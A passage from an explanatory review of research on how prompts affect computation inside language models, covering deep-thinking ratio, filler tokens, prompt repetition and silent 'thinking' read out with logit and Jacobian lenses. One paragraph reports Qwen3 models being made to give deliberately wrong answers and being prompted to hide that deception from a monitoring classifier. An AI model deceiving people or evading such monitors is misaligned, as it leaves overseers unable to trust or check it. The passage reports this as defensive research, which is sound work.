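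These correlations look stronger than they are because each is computed from only five points. If the five groups scored 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 64% and their DTRs were evenly spaced, the correlation would be a perfect 1, though DTR would hardly help to predict whether a given answer was right. With so few points, high correlations can also easily arise by chance. For five independent points, significance at the usual 5% level requires a correlation of at least 0.878, and 12 of the 32 reach it. The consistent sign is more convincing than the size of any one correlation, although the 32 combinations share models and questions, so they aren't independent tests.

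The result also depends on how the researchers measured distance. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.869 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, 0.633 with cosine similarity and −0.698 with the KL divergence. The comparison is a little unfair to the alternatives because the researchers used the same settings for measures with different scales. They also tried several values of g and ρ, and the trend was weaker at g = 0.25. Oddly, they report that a lower ρ reduced DTR. By their formula, a lower ρ lets more layers count as deep, so DTR could only stay the same or rise.

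A second experiment used DTR to choose between answers to the same question, which removes differences in difficulty between questions. GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort answered each question 48 times, and the researchers took a majority vote among the half with the highest DTR. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was 94.7%, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48, and on another competition both methods scored 80.0%. The gain is small, but the method uses only about half the tokens, because the researchers calculated DTR from the first 50 tokens of each answer and stopped the lower-DTR half early.

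It is surprising that the first 50 tokens were enough, because in the sample answers that Chen and colleagues print, the model uses roughly that many to restate the problem. If DTR at this stage already predicts which answers will be right, it probably reflects something other than the effort the model later puts into the solution.

Yauw and colleagues doubt that DTR is informative by itself, because so many tokens count as deep. In three R1-distilled models, they selected tokens whose internal states had an unusually strong statistical link to the correct answer. Between 63% and 94% of the selected tokens were deep-thinking, depending on the model and the subject, but the selected tokens made up no more than about 10% of all deep-thinking tokens. The 63% to 94% range is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all tokens were deep-thinking. If that share were 80%, we would expect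 about 80% of the selected tokens to be deep-thinking even if the two properties were unrelated.

### Whether the two measures conflict

Effective depth hardly changes with difficulty, while DTR varies with accuracy. Both results can hold, because Hu and colleagues averaged over whole datasets and Chen and colleagues compared individual answers, token by token. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a wrong answer has a DTR of 13.9% and a correct answer to the same question has a DTR of 19.0%. If the additional 5.1% of tokens settled at layer 33 instead of layer 25, the average settling depth would rise by 0.051 × 8, or about 0.4 of a layer, which is too little to show up reliably in an effective depth given in whole layers.

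The findings on difficulty are also compatible. Chen and colleagues found that, overall, DTR was lower on the questions that models got wrong. If harder questions made models settle later, DTR should tend to be higher on those questions, so the results give no reason to think that difficulty makes models settle later.

The two papers disagree about what late changes mean. In DTR, a prediction that is still changing in the last 15% of the layers counts as a sign of more thinking. Csordás and colleagues would count changes that late as refinement of a result mostly computed in the first half of the network. Their skipping experiments show that the late layers affect the answer, so the changes are part of used compute. But a late change could be a step of reasoning or a choice between two phrasings, and neither measure distinguishes between the two.

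Neither study varied the wording of the task. Hu and colleagues changed the models and the questions, and in Chen and colleagues' main experiment, answers to the same question differed because of random sampling. So neither can show that a better-worded prompt makes a model use more of its layers. The correlation between DTR and accuracy also doesn't show that a prompt that raised DTR would raise accuracy.

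Chen and colleagues come closest to comparing prompts in an appendix, where they test GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025 and the science questions at three effort settings that differ only in the system prompt. Low effort gave the highest DTR and the lowest accuracy, and high effort gave the reverse. Within a single setting, though, a higher DTR usually goes with better answers.

Chen and colleagues suggest that at high effort the model spreads its work over more tokens, so each token needs less revision in the deep layers. They warn that DTR may not be comparable between models or between modes of one model. The same caution should apply to comparing DTR between two prompts that make the model write differently.

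### How the mix of words changes the ratio

Predictions for different kinds of words settle at different depths. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* traced predictions through four open-weight models on passages from Wikipedia. Punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of" appeared at earlier layers than nouns, verbs and adjectives. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an answer from GPT-OSS-120B, where "and" and "is" settled early, while the tokens after a plus or equals sign settled late.

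Predictions of common words may stop changing at an early layer partly because models guess these words by default. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports that in Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer but only about a third of the final ones. If the right word turns out to be "the", an early guess of "the" is correct before the model has used much of the context.

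DTR is therefore an average over kinds of tokens, and the mix matters. If a share w_k of the tokens is of kind k and a fraction r_k of that kind is deep-thinking, then

$$\text{DTR} = \sum_k w_k \, r_k$$

Suppose a 100-token answer has 60 function words, 5% of them deep-thinking, and 40 content words, 40% of them deep-thinking. Then 3 + 16 = 19 tokens are deep-thinking, and the DTR is 0.19. If the prompt asks for a terse style and the model drops 50 of the function words, 0.5 + 16 = 16.5 of the remaining 50 tokens are deep-thinking on average. The DTR rises by almost three quarters, to 0.33, although the model processes each kind of token as before.

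This *composition effect* could explain some or all of the difference between effort settings, if GPT-OSS writes more tersely at low effort. In the answer from GPT-OSS-120B, the number 13 settled at earlier layers after its first appearance, so a long answer that repeats the same numbers would also have a lower DTR. Long names also lower DTR. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that when a fact takes several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token needs the most layers and the others appear at much earlier layers.

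Because DTR is a ratio, it can also fall while the number of deep-thinking tokens rises. The wrong answer had a DTR of 13.9% over 27,724 tokens, and the correct one had a DTR of 19.0% over 3,725. The wrong answer therefore contained about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, over five times the roughly 710 in the correct one.

Researchers could remove the effect of word choice by giving the model the same answer text under both prompts and comparing the settling depth at each position. When the output is a single token, as it often is in an immediate-answer test, DTR can only be 0 or 1, so the layer at which the answer settles is more informative. Both measures cover only the tokens the model writes, so they leave out any work it does while reading the prompt, including work at filler positions.

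## Filler tokens and repeated questions

A prompt with 100 dots between the question and the answer makes the model run all its layers at 100 more positions. The computation at each dot can use the whole question, and the computation that produces the answer can use the results from every dot.

### Parallel work at extra positions

Suppose a hypothetical 60-layer model needs 15 layers for an addition and can do only one addition at a time at each position. If it has to answer (12 + 19) × (33 + 8) immediately, it can compute 31 by layer 15 and 41 by layer 30 at the last position, which leaves 30 layers for the multiplication. If two dots follow the question, the model can compute 31 at one dot and 41 at the other, both by layer 15. The answer position can then use both sums from layer 16 on, which leaves 45 layers for the multiplication.

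Dots don't help in this way with ((12 + 19) × 33) − 8, because each step needs the result of the one before. Filler adds a lot of parallel work but almost no serial depth.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) makes this argument formally. Earlier proofs show that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Filler tokens make the circuit wider but not deeper, so if their number also grows no faster than a power of that length, the model still can't solve problems outside TC⁰. Computer scientists believe these include deciding whether a path connects two points in an arbitrary network, which a model can do with a long enough chain of thought.

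Filler tokens could still help with problems inside TC⁰. Pfau and colleagues point to statements of the form "there is an x, a y and a z such that...", where each added variable multiplies the number of combinations to check. With enough filler tokens, the model can check each combination at a separate position.

### Training a model to use dots

The first tests on commercial models found no benefit from filler tokens. Pfau and colleagues recount that Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced chains of thought with dots and got no improvement over immediate answers. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 scored the same with filler as without it on common question-answering and maths benchmarks.

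Goyal and colleagues instead trained models on text containing *pause tokens*, which have no meaning and only delay the answer. According to the summary in *Reading Between the Dots*, models that saw pause tokens from the start of training improved on several benchmarks, while adding them only in a later round of training gave mixed results.

Pfau and colleagues tested whether ordinary dots could do the same job, using a task that suits parallel work. In this task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three strings qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

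A list of 12 strings has 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs, and the model can divide the pairs among the dots. In one layer, it adds up a pair at each dot. In the next, it checks at each dot whether a third string brings the total to zero. At the answer token, it then checks whether there was a match at any dot. This takes dozens of additions but only three steps that must happen in order.

The researchers trained a model with four layers and 34 million parameters from scratch. On lists of six strings, it learned the task with or without dots. On lists of 12, it reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without dots it reached 66%, which is close to guessing, even though that version went through its training data five times as often.

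To check whether the dots held useful results, the researchers froze a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. This fits the pairing method, which should need only about half the dots because there were about twice as many dots as pairs.

The model learned this only under favourable conditions. Half of the training examples had dots, and the other half had the sums of the pairs written out instead. When the researchers trained on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, the same as without filler. They also tried written reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier results, as in most reasoning that people write, and in eight of nine runs the model didn't learn to use dots from it.

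Pfau and colleagues concluded that language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, though larger ones might if their training text taught them enough parallel methods. They also expected whole-number addition to be too simple for filler to help large models, but this turned out to be wrong.

### Filler without special training

In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) found gains from filler in models that had not been trained with it. They inserted 16 to 8,192 copies of a single character, such as a space, a dash or a full stop, before the final "Answer:" in questions from MMLU and ARC. The smallest model, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, gained up to 12.4 percentage points. The larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly gained much less.

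The 12.4-point gain probably didn't come from extra reasoning. It was the best result from many combinations of character and length, so luck probably contributed. It is also strangely large for these benchmarks, on which Kurtulush found that even written reasoning added no more than 4.6 points in other models. Jang and colleagues scored each question by comparing the probabilities of the option letters, so a small model that tends to favour one letter could improve just because the filler weakened that bias. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy nearly always fell to between 20% and 30%, about what guessing gives with four options.

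On maths problems, the researchers also moved the filler to after "Answer:", and scores dropped sharply. They suggest that a long run of one character makes that character the most likely next token. The model is more likely to continue with an answer when the prompt ends with "Answer:".

The evidence for larger models is much better. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two open-weight mixture-of-experts models with 671 billion and one trillion parameters. They used four kinds of question:

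- One-fact addition asks for a sum such as Mozart's age at death plus 93.
- Two-fact addition asks for the sum of two elements' atomic numbers.
- Letter position asks, for example, for the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana.
- A system of equations defines some variables and asks for a value that depends on one of them.

In one of the systems, *bec* is 50, *cad* is twice *bec* minus 21, and the question asks for twice *cad* minus 29. The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, while ignoring irrelevant variables. Unlike the other three tasks, this one requires no facts from memory.

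The prompt gave five sample questions with answers, each with the same kind of filler as the real question, and told the model how much filler to expect. These are the accuracies without and with filler:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two-fact addition | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letter position | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

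The researchers tried several lengths of filler, so the second figures may be slightly too high. But every length gave a statistically significant gain on the equations. The two models' scores on that task aren't comparable, because the researchers gave Kimi K2 easier equations, with smaller constants and no multiplication by 3. It would have answered too few of the harder ones correctly for a gain to show.

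DeepSeek V3's gain on two-fact addition is small, and many answers changed in each direction. With a count as filler, 135 of 1,500 answers went from wrong to right. The researchers report a p-value of about 0.0005 for these paired answers, which implies that roughly 85 went from right to wrong.

The equations gained most, which is surprising because their steps form a chain, and filler shouldn't be able to shorten a chain. But four steps are few for a model with about 60 layers, so depth may not have been the limit. The model also has to find the right variable among several with nonsense names, and it can do this kind of search at many positions at once. The logit lens results support this reading. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another at the answer position, with earlier values in lower layers. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same order by layer but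 were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The researchers present this as a visual comparison on one task and don't claim to have shown that the methods differ.

The effect of filler depends on its content and placement, not only on the number of positions it adds. On one-fact addition, dots, a count and the alphabet worked about equally well, but accuracy was about ten points lower when the researchers scrambled the order of the numbers or letters. Filler placed before the question gave no gain.

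The effect isn't universal among large models. Qwen 3 480B improved only from 43% to 47% on letter position and not at all on addition. For closed models, *Reading Between the Dots* cites earlier results in which Gemini and Claude models benefited from filler on questions that chain several facts. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-fact chains rose from 18% to 34% when the filler was a count to 300.

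Kimi K2.5, which was trained to reason in writing, also gained from filler when the researchers suppressed that reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition and from 31% to 46% on equations. The researchers then let it write the filler itself. It followed the required format in 927 of 1,300 attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on equations was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with a count to 25.

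Filler that the model writes is similar to filler supplied in the prompt, because a dot enters the next pass as the same input in both cases. The sequence is also fixed in advance, so the model can't use its choice of token to carry a result from one pass to the next. However, discarding the other 373 attempts could have changed the mix of questions, and the advantage of counting over dots may come from its greater length, since a number in the count can take two tokens where a dot takes one.

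### One sum, followed through the network

A model asked "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", with ten dots before the answer, has to recall 74 and 6 and add them to get 80. *Reading Between the Dots* traces such sums in DeepSeek V3 using attention, the logit lens and the KV cache.

The researchers measured attention on one-fact sums, and two-fact sums presumably work similarly. With or without filler, 70% to 90% of the answer position's attention went to the instructions and sample questions. At layer 40, the question received 15.8% of that position's attention without filler and only 3% to 4% with it, while ten dots received 13% and a hundred dots 18%. The dots in turn attended to the question and to one another, so information about tungsten and carbon would reach the answer mainly through the dots. Attention weights alone can't show whether the dots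 contain any useful information.

The logit lens shows some of what the dots contain. For each layer and position, the researchers checked how often the model's highest-ranked number matched one of the values in the sum. They did this for the 244 of 1,000 two-fact sums that the model got right. The first value, 74 in our example, was clearest at the label "Filler:" just after the question, where it ranked highest in 79% of sums at layer 50. The second value, 6, was clearest at one of the dots, in 58% of sums at layer 51. The total, 80, appeared last and ranked highest at the answer position in 88% of sums at layer 59.

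These layer numbers leave only eight or nine layers between the values and their total. The model may well have had the values earlier in a form the logit lens can't read. The readings do establish that the model does the two lookups at separate positions and the addition after them.

When the model got a sum wrong, it usually still had both values but not the total. The missing total isn't very informative, because a model about to give a wrong answer is unlikely to rank the right one highly. But the presence of both values suggests that the model uses filler to do the lookups, which can run in parallel, and fails at the addition. This would explain why two-fact addition gained so little. It doesn't explain why one-fact addition, which ends with the same kind of step, gained 18 points in DeepSeek V3.

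The third method, a *KV-cache transplant*, tests whether the model uses what the dots contain. The researchers run the model on two questions, called the donor and the target, and save the keys and values of every layer. They then replace the target's keys and values at the filler positions with the donor's before the model answers the target question. Suppose the target's answer is 80 and the donor asks for iridium plus carbon, which is 77 + 6 = 83. The transplant should make 83 more likely if the model uses the dots' contents; otherwise the model should still favor 80.

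The transplant did make the donor's answer more likely. With 50 dots, and pairs of questions that differed only in the first element, it raised that answer from 88th to 18th among possible next tokens, a gain of 70 places. The researchers then transplanted only the 12 positions where the logit lens could read the first value reasonably often, which gave a gain of 65 places. Transplanting the other 41 positions gave a gain of only 12 places. Results for the second element were similar, so the positions that appear to hold a value also affect the answer most.

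The model rarely gave the donor's answer. It did so in 7.4% of pairs when the first element differed and in 2.8% when the second did. The rate was 13% for one-fact sums with 100 dots, and 22% in pairs where the model had originally got the donor right and the target wrong. On the equations, a transplant changed the answer in 34.7% of pairs but produced the donor's answer in only 6.4%, so most of these changes came from disrupting the computation without replacing it.

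Low swap rates don't weaken the argument much, because after a transplant the model can still read the original question, which conflicts with the donor's dots. The bigger limitation is that a transplant shows that the model uses the dots, not that using them helps. The answer position might be getting from the dots what it would otherwise have got directly from the question. Showing that the computation at the dots is useful also requires gains in accuracy. DeepSeek V3 has both the transplant evidence and the accuracy gains, which makes it the clearest case so far of a prompt adding compute that the model uses without adding any written reasoning.

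### Filler that can't read the question

Other gains from filler seem to have a different cause. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B, including digits of pi, animal names and Fibonacci numbers. The task was to multiply two four-digit numbers. Random numbers and digits of pi lowered accuracy when the prompt had no sample questions, but raised it when the prompt had ten. The fillers that had helped most without sample questions lowered accuracy when there were ten.

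In one experiment on multiplication without sample questions, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, and the gain remained. The filler positions had no access to the question, so the filler must have helped in some way other than by adding computation on it. They suggest that it may help by changing how the model spreads its attention or by shifting the answer's position.

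On a second task, counting the variables in a piece of code, animal names helped Qwen3-235B a lot and Fibonacci numbers only a little. Copying the states of the first 30 of its 94 layers from animal-name filler into a run with Fibonacci filler closed more than 90% of the gap. From layer 15 on, a simple classifier predicted the right answer better from the states at the animal names than from those at the Fibonacci numbers. This suggests that information about the answer builds up in the filler, but doesn't show that the model uses it. The researchers note that the early states could influence later computation without containing partial results.

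Filler can also change an answer's format. In Qwen3.5-397B, using lists of animals, fruits or colours as filler cut multiplication accuracy from about 91% to almost zero, because the model wrote long answers instead of short ones.

In the same study, a count to 100 raised Kimi K2.5's score by 3.1 points on multiplication but lowered it by 0.6 on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. DeepSeek V3.2, a successor to V3, gained 7.3 points on multiplication and lost 1.8 on the nested arithmetic. The nested problems need a longer chain of steps than the four-step systems of equations, where Kimi K2.5 had gained 15 points, so the chain may have been too long for filler to help. But some closed models gained on the same nested problems, so filler doesn't stop working at a fixed number of steps.

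### Repeating the whole prompt

Repeating the prompt also adds positions, but unlike filler dots, the repeated tokens contain the problem. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek by giving them the whole prompt twice and asking for an answer without reasoning.

Their explanation starts from the rule that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. For example, a prompt might list 50 names and then ask for the 25th. The model processes the names before it reaches the request, and it can't revise their states in the KV cache afterward. If the prompt is repeated, each name in the second copy can attend to the request in the first. The model can then identify the 25th name as the answer when it processes that name, so at the answer token it only has to retrieve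 it.

Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21.3% of such questions right with one copy and 97.3% with two. Leviathan and colleagues designed this task to show repetition at its best, and the gains on ordinary benchmarks were smaller. As their explanation predicts, repetition helped more on multiple-choice questions when the options came before the question than when they came after.

Across ten tests and seven models, repeating the question significantly improved performance in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worsened it in none. The significance threshold was a p-value below 0.1. In 70 independent comparisons, chance alone would produce about seven significant results, with declines as likely as improvements, which is far from the 47 improvements and no declines observed.

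Repetition helped less often when Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, winning only 5 of 28 comparisons and losing one. They point out that written reasoning often begins by restating the problem, which already gives the model a second copy. Reasoning also gives the model many other ways to make up for a poor first reading. The benefit of repetition is therefore largely confined to the conditions that a short-reasoning test imposes.

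Like dots, a second copy of the question adds almost no serial depth, but it lets the model do relevant work at more positions. The 2024 study of dots included a small example of this in trained models. Researchers shifted all the digits in a list by amounts revealed only by the last token of the input, then had the model count the pairs that added up to zero. The best model reached 78.7% accuracy without extra tokens and 93.6% when it could go through the list again after seeing the last token.

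Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, found no such benefit. They tested five models on three reading-comprehension datasets, stating the question one, three or five times. On HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, DeepSeek V3 scored 63%, 63% and 62% respectively when given the passage. Across all models and settings, the differences between the three levels of repetition were not statistically significant (p = 0.70).

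In two of their four settings, the passage came first and only the question was repeated, word for word or paraphrased, so the model never reread the passage knowing the question. A third setting had only a short question to answer from memory, so there was little to reread. The results from these three settings therefore don't directly contradict Leviathan and colleagues. The fourth comes closest to contradicting them, because it put the question both before and after the passage. If the problem were reading the passage without knowing the question, this should have helped, but DeepSeek V3 again scored 63% on HotPotQA, and GPT-4o-mini went from 58% to 56%. Perhaps these models can easily find a fact in a short passage without knowing the question in advance. On the SQuAD dataset, DeepSeek V3 already scored 98%, so it had little room to improve.

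The study could also have missed a benefit for weaker models. Without a passage, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 24% to 30% on HotPotQA when the question appeared five times, and by two or three points on the other two datasets. Shaier and colleagues ran their significance test on the pooled results of all models, so a gain in only one model would be hard to detect. The prompts printed in the paper also don't tell the models to answer immediately, so the models were free to write something first.

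### Why dots helped in one study and not in another

As a control, Leviathan and colleagues also padded each prompt with full stops to the length of a repeated one, which didn't improve performance. Their models included DeepSeek V3, whose accuracy on equations nearly doubled with filler in *Reading Between the Dots*.

An obvious difference between the two studies is the wording of their prompts. In the padded prompt, the dots were followed by an instruction to ignore them as irrelevant and answer the question above. In the other study, the prompt introduced the filler as a normal part of the format. An instruction to ignore the dots might well make a model attend to them less, and passing information from the question through the dots to the answer depends on that attention.

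Another difference is the sample questions. *Reading Between the Dots* used five that showed the model filler followed by a correct answer, while the prompts that Leviathan and colleagues print have none. The Qwen3-235B results show that sample questions can determine whether a given filler helps or harms, although Jang and colleagues got gains in smaller models without any sample questions.

The tasks also differ, but that alone probably doesn't account for the difference in results. Three of the seven benchmarks in the repetition study are multiple-choice tests that mostly require recall, so a model has little to use the dots for. But the study also included GSM8K and MATH, where a model that isn't allowed to write out its reasoning has to do many steps internally. If DeepSeek V3 can use dots to solve systems of equations, they should help at least a little on those two benchmarks.

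Even the prompts without dots may have contained filler. The repetition study's multiple-choice prompts put an instruction about the answer's format after the question and its options. This instruction is over a dozen words long and the same for every such question, so the model could use it as filler. The other study put its instructions before the question and the label "Answer:" almost immediately after it. If the format instruction does act as filler, adding dots would make more of a difference to the other study's prompts than to the repetition study's. Neither study tested this.

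The two studies may have used different versions of DeepSeek V3. Leviathan and colleagues ran their tests in February and March 2025. The other researchers examined the internal states of the version dated 24 March 2025, so most of the earlier tests probably used its predecessor. Leviathan and colleagues also show the padding scores only in charts, where a gain of a few points, like DeepSeek V3's on two-fact addition, is easy to overlook.

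The wording and the missing sample questions seem the most likely causes, because either could stop a model from using dots that it can use. This would be easy to test by giving a single version of DeepSeek V3 the same equations and dots, with and without sample questions, and with and without the instruction to ignore the dots. The padding control supports its designers' conclusion that the gains from repetition on their tasks didn't come from length alone. It is much weaker evidence that models can't compute anything over dots.

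## Instructions to think harder without writing

Filler and repetition give a model more positions to compute in. An instruction such as "Think carefully before you answer" adds only a handful, and a tester can control for these by comparing it with an instruction of the same length, such as "Go with your first impression". The model then does the same amount of arithmetic under both instructions. If it must also answer immediately, it writes no reasoning under either, so any systematic difference in its answers must come from the wording.

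An instruction placed before the problem can change how the model processes the problem, because later positions can attend to earlier ones. If the instruction comes after the problem, it can affect only the positions that follow the problem. In both cases, the layers perform the same operations on different numbers. This may improve the answer, but a better answer alone doesn't show that more of the arithmetic contributed to it.

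### Intuitive and correct answers

Hu and Franke (2024), in *Deep and Shallow Thinking in a Single Forward Pass*, paired cognitive reflection problems, which have an intuitive but wrong answer, with contrasting statements meant to trigger deeper or shallower thinking. They didn't let the models write any intermediate reasoning. Some statements were about general personality traits, others about metabolic, physical or social circumstances. Both kinds appeared to shift the models' preferences between the correct answer and the intuitive one. Hu and Franke call this evidence suggestive. In a follow-up, *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) describe the earlier work as exploratory and its set of models as small.

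An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business gives an example of a cognitive reflection problem that researchers have put to GPT models. The number of lilies in a lake doubles every day, and after 10 days they cover the whole lake. How many days do they take to cover half of it? The answer is 9, because the lake must be half covered one day before it is full. The answer that comes to mind is 5, half of 10, but on day 5 the lilies cover only 1/2⁵, or about 3%, of the lake.

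People have to slow down to get this doubling puzzle right, but it isn't clear that a model needs more computation to produce the correct answer, 9, than the wrong answer, 5. Each takes one operation on the number in the question, either 10 − 1 or 10 ÷ 2. The hard part is choosing the operation, and models were probably trained on many doubling puzzles. A statement about a careful person may just make the model more likely to give the kind of answer that person would give.

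Suppose a model gives 5 a probability of 60% and 9, the correct answer, 40% (these numbers are invented). The log-odds of 9 over 5 are ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. If a statement about being careful adds 0.6 to the log-odds, they become 0.19, and the probability of 9 rises to 55%. The model now gets the problem right, though it may have computed both candidates exactly as before.

Hu and Franke also applied the logit lens, which showed the intuitive answer ahead in early layers even when the model finally preferred the correct one. This looks like a quick guess followed by a correction. In the follow-up, Hu, Lepori and Franke measured the pattern using the log-odds of the correct answer over the intuitive one at each layer:

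$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{correct}) - \log p_\ell(\text{intuitive})$$

If m is the lowest value of Δ at any layer and L is the last layer, their "change of mind" measure is

$$\text{CoM} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m \ge 0 \\ \min(0, \Delta_L) - m & \text{if } m < 0 \end{cases}$$

A second measure, time to decision, is the first layer from which Δ stays at or above zero. (The printed formula takes the highest layer number that meets this condition, which would always be the last layer, so the lowest is presumably intended.) In a six-layer model where Δ for the lily problem is −0.5, −2.0, −1.2, −0.3, 0.8 and 1.5, the change of mind is 2.0 and the time to decision is 5.

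They tested 18 language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, Chicago is a tempting answer for the capital of Illinois, which is Springfield. On questions like this, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 favoured the wrong city in its middle layers and the right one at the end. GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, and the largest Llama model favoured the right one throughout.

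The change-of-mind measure didn't follow the pattern on syllogisms or on sentences about gender and professions. These two tasks rely most on reasoning and so are closest to cognitive reflection problems, which limits how much the follow-up supports the original finding. An early preference for Chicago could also arise simply because early layers tend to favour common words. The follow-up compared different questions rather than different instructions, so it doesn't test whether telling a model to think harder changes when it starts to favour the correct answer.

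### Thinking about one thing while writing another

A prompt can also change what a model represents while its output stays the same. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) asked nine Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and in a comparison condition told them not to think about the word.

To measure how strongly a model represents aquariums, Lindsey asked it to "Tell me about aquariums", recorded its internal state just before the reply, and subtracted the average state for other words. The difference is a *concept vector*, a direction in the residual stream that represents aquariums. The cosine similarity between this vector and the residual stream at each token of the written sentence measures the strength of the representation at that token.

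All the models represented the word more strongly when the prompt told them to think about it than when it told them not to. Even when told not to, they represented it somewhat more strongly than the baseline for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. When the prompt only mentioned the word in a positive or negative statement, the difference between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation faded to baseline by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on the text.

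Lindsey suggests that the instruction makes the model tag certain tokens as worth attending to, and that attention then carries more of the word's representation to the positions of the sentence. This mechanism would be fairly simple, and results from smaller models favour it. In 2026, researchers repeated the test on 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging from 270 million to 235 billion parameters, and found the same gap in all of them. It generally appeared in the second half of the layers. The gap showed no clear trend with model size after the researchers adjusted for how much it varied between sentences, whereas a skill that depended on sophisticated reasoning would probably improve with size.

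The apparent size of the effect depends heavily on how it is measured. A separate replication, *intentional control of internal states in gemma 3 27b*, adds a baseline prompt that never mentions the word. By cosine similarity, the difference between thinking and not thinking about the word was small compared with the normal variation among 99 unrelated words. The author then used a trained decoder to turn single internal states into English descriptions, and had GPT-4.1 score from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the word. Over eight words and 16 sentences, the average score was 54.4 when the prompt told the model to think about the word, 1.2 when it told the model not to, and 0.04 when it didn't mention the word. So a small change in cosine similarity can accompany a very clear difference in content, and neither measure shows how much computation the model did.

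The concept was strongest where the word could plausibly come next. In "They watched the sunset from the rooftop", the representation of "blood" was stronger at "the", which "blood" could follow, than at "sunset". The model also changed the sentence in 712 of 2,500 attempts (28%) when told to think about a word, usually by working the word into it, but in only four of 2,500 when told not to think about it. At least part of this model's apparent silent thought therefore seems to be a suppressed tendency to write the word.

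Prompts seem to be better at adding an irrelevant word to a model's internal state than at removing something the model is using. The study of 14 models had two of them, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, deliberately give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge, and used a simple classifier to detect the deception from their internal states. Some prompts also told the models to suppress the signal that the classifier was looking for, but the classifier worked about as well as before, or better.

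### Silent arithmetic

Keeping a word active involves little computation, so a calculation is a better test of whether an instruction can make a model do extra work. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried this with Claude models. They read the internal states with the *Jacobian lens*, a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change to the residual stream h at position t changes the final residual stream at that position and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

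$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The lens multiplies a state by this matrix before applying the unembedding W_U:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result ranks the words that the state tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text. If J were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the ordinary logit lens.

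In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. Words for the mental task, such as "imagine" and "thinking", also ranked highly. When the model copied the same sentence while evaluating 3² − 2, the lens showed "arithmetic" at the same point in lower layers, "nine" further up, "seven" above that, and the rest of "crookedly" in the last layers.

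Across many trials, the target word or number almost never appeared without an instruction, but it appeared in a substantial share of trials when the prompt told the model to focus on it. That share tended to rise with model size. It was much lower, but not zero, when the prompt said to ignore the target. A bare mention of the target could work almost as well as an instruction to focus on it, and "Don't think about X" suppressed X less than milder instructions to ignore it did.

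Lindsey's results for bare mentions don't necessarily conflict with this. The controls compared positive mentions with negative ones, and the gap would be small if both activated the concept equally.

The arithmetic test comes closest to showing that wording can determine whether a model does a calculation during a forward pass. But the lens detects only results in a form that the model could readily put into words. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrate this with passages that have lines of a fixed width. When Sonnet 4.5 continued one such passage, it ended its line at about the right place, so it must have kept track of the width, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions and it answered 46. Swapping the representations of numbers in the forties for ones in the sixties changed this answer to 65, but the same swap didn't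 move the line break.

So the question put into readable form something the model was already tracking in another form. The same could be true of the "seven", though evaluating 3² − 2 is less useful when the model is instructed to ignore the expression, and copying the sentence requires no arithmetic. Even if the instruction caused the calculation, the calculation contributed nothing to the output, so it doesn't count as used compute.

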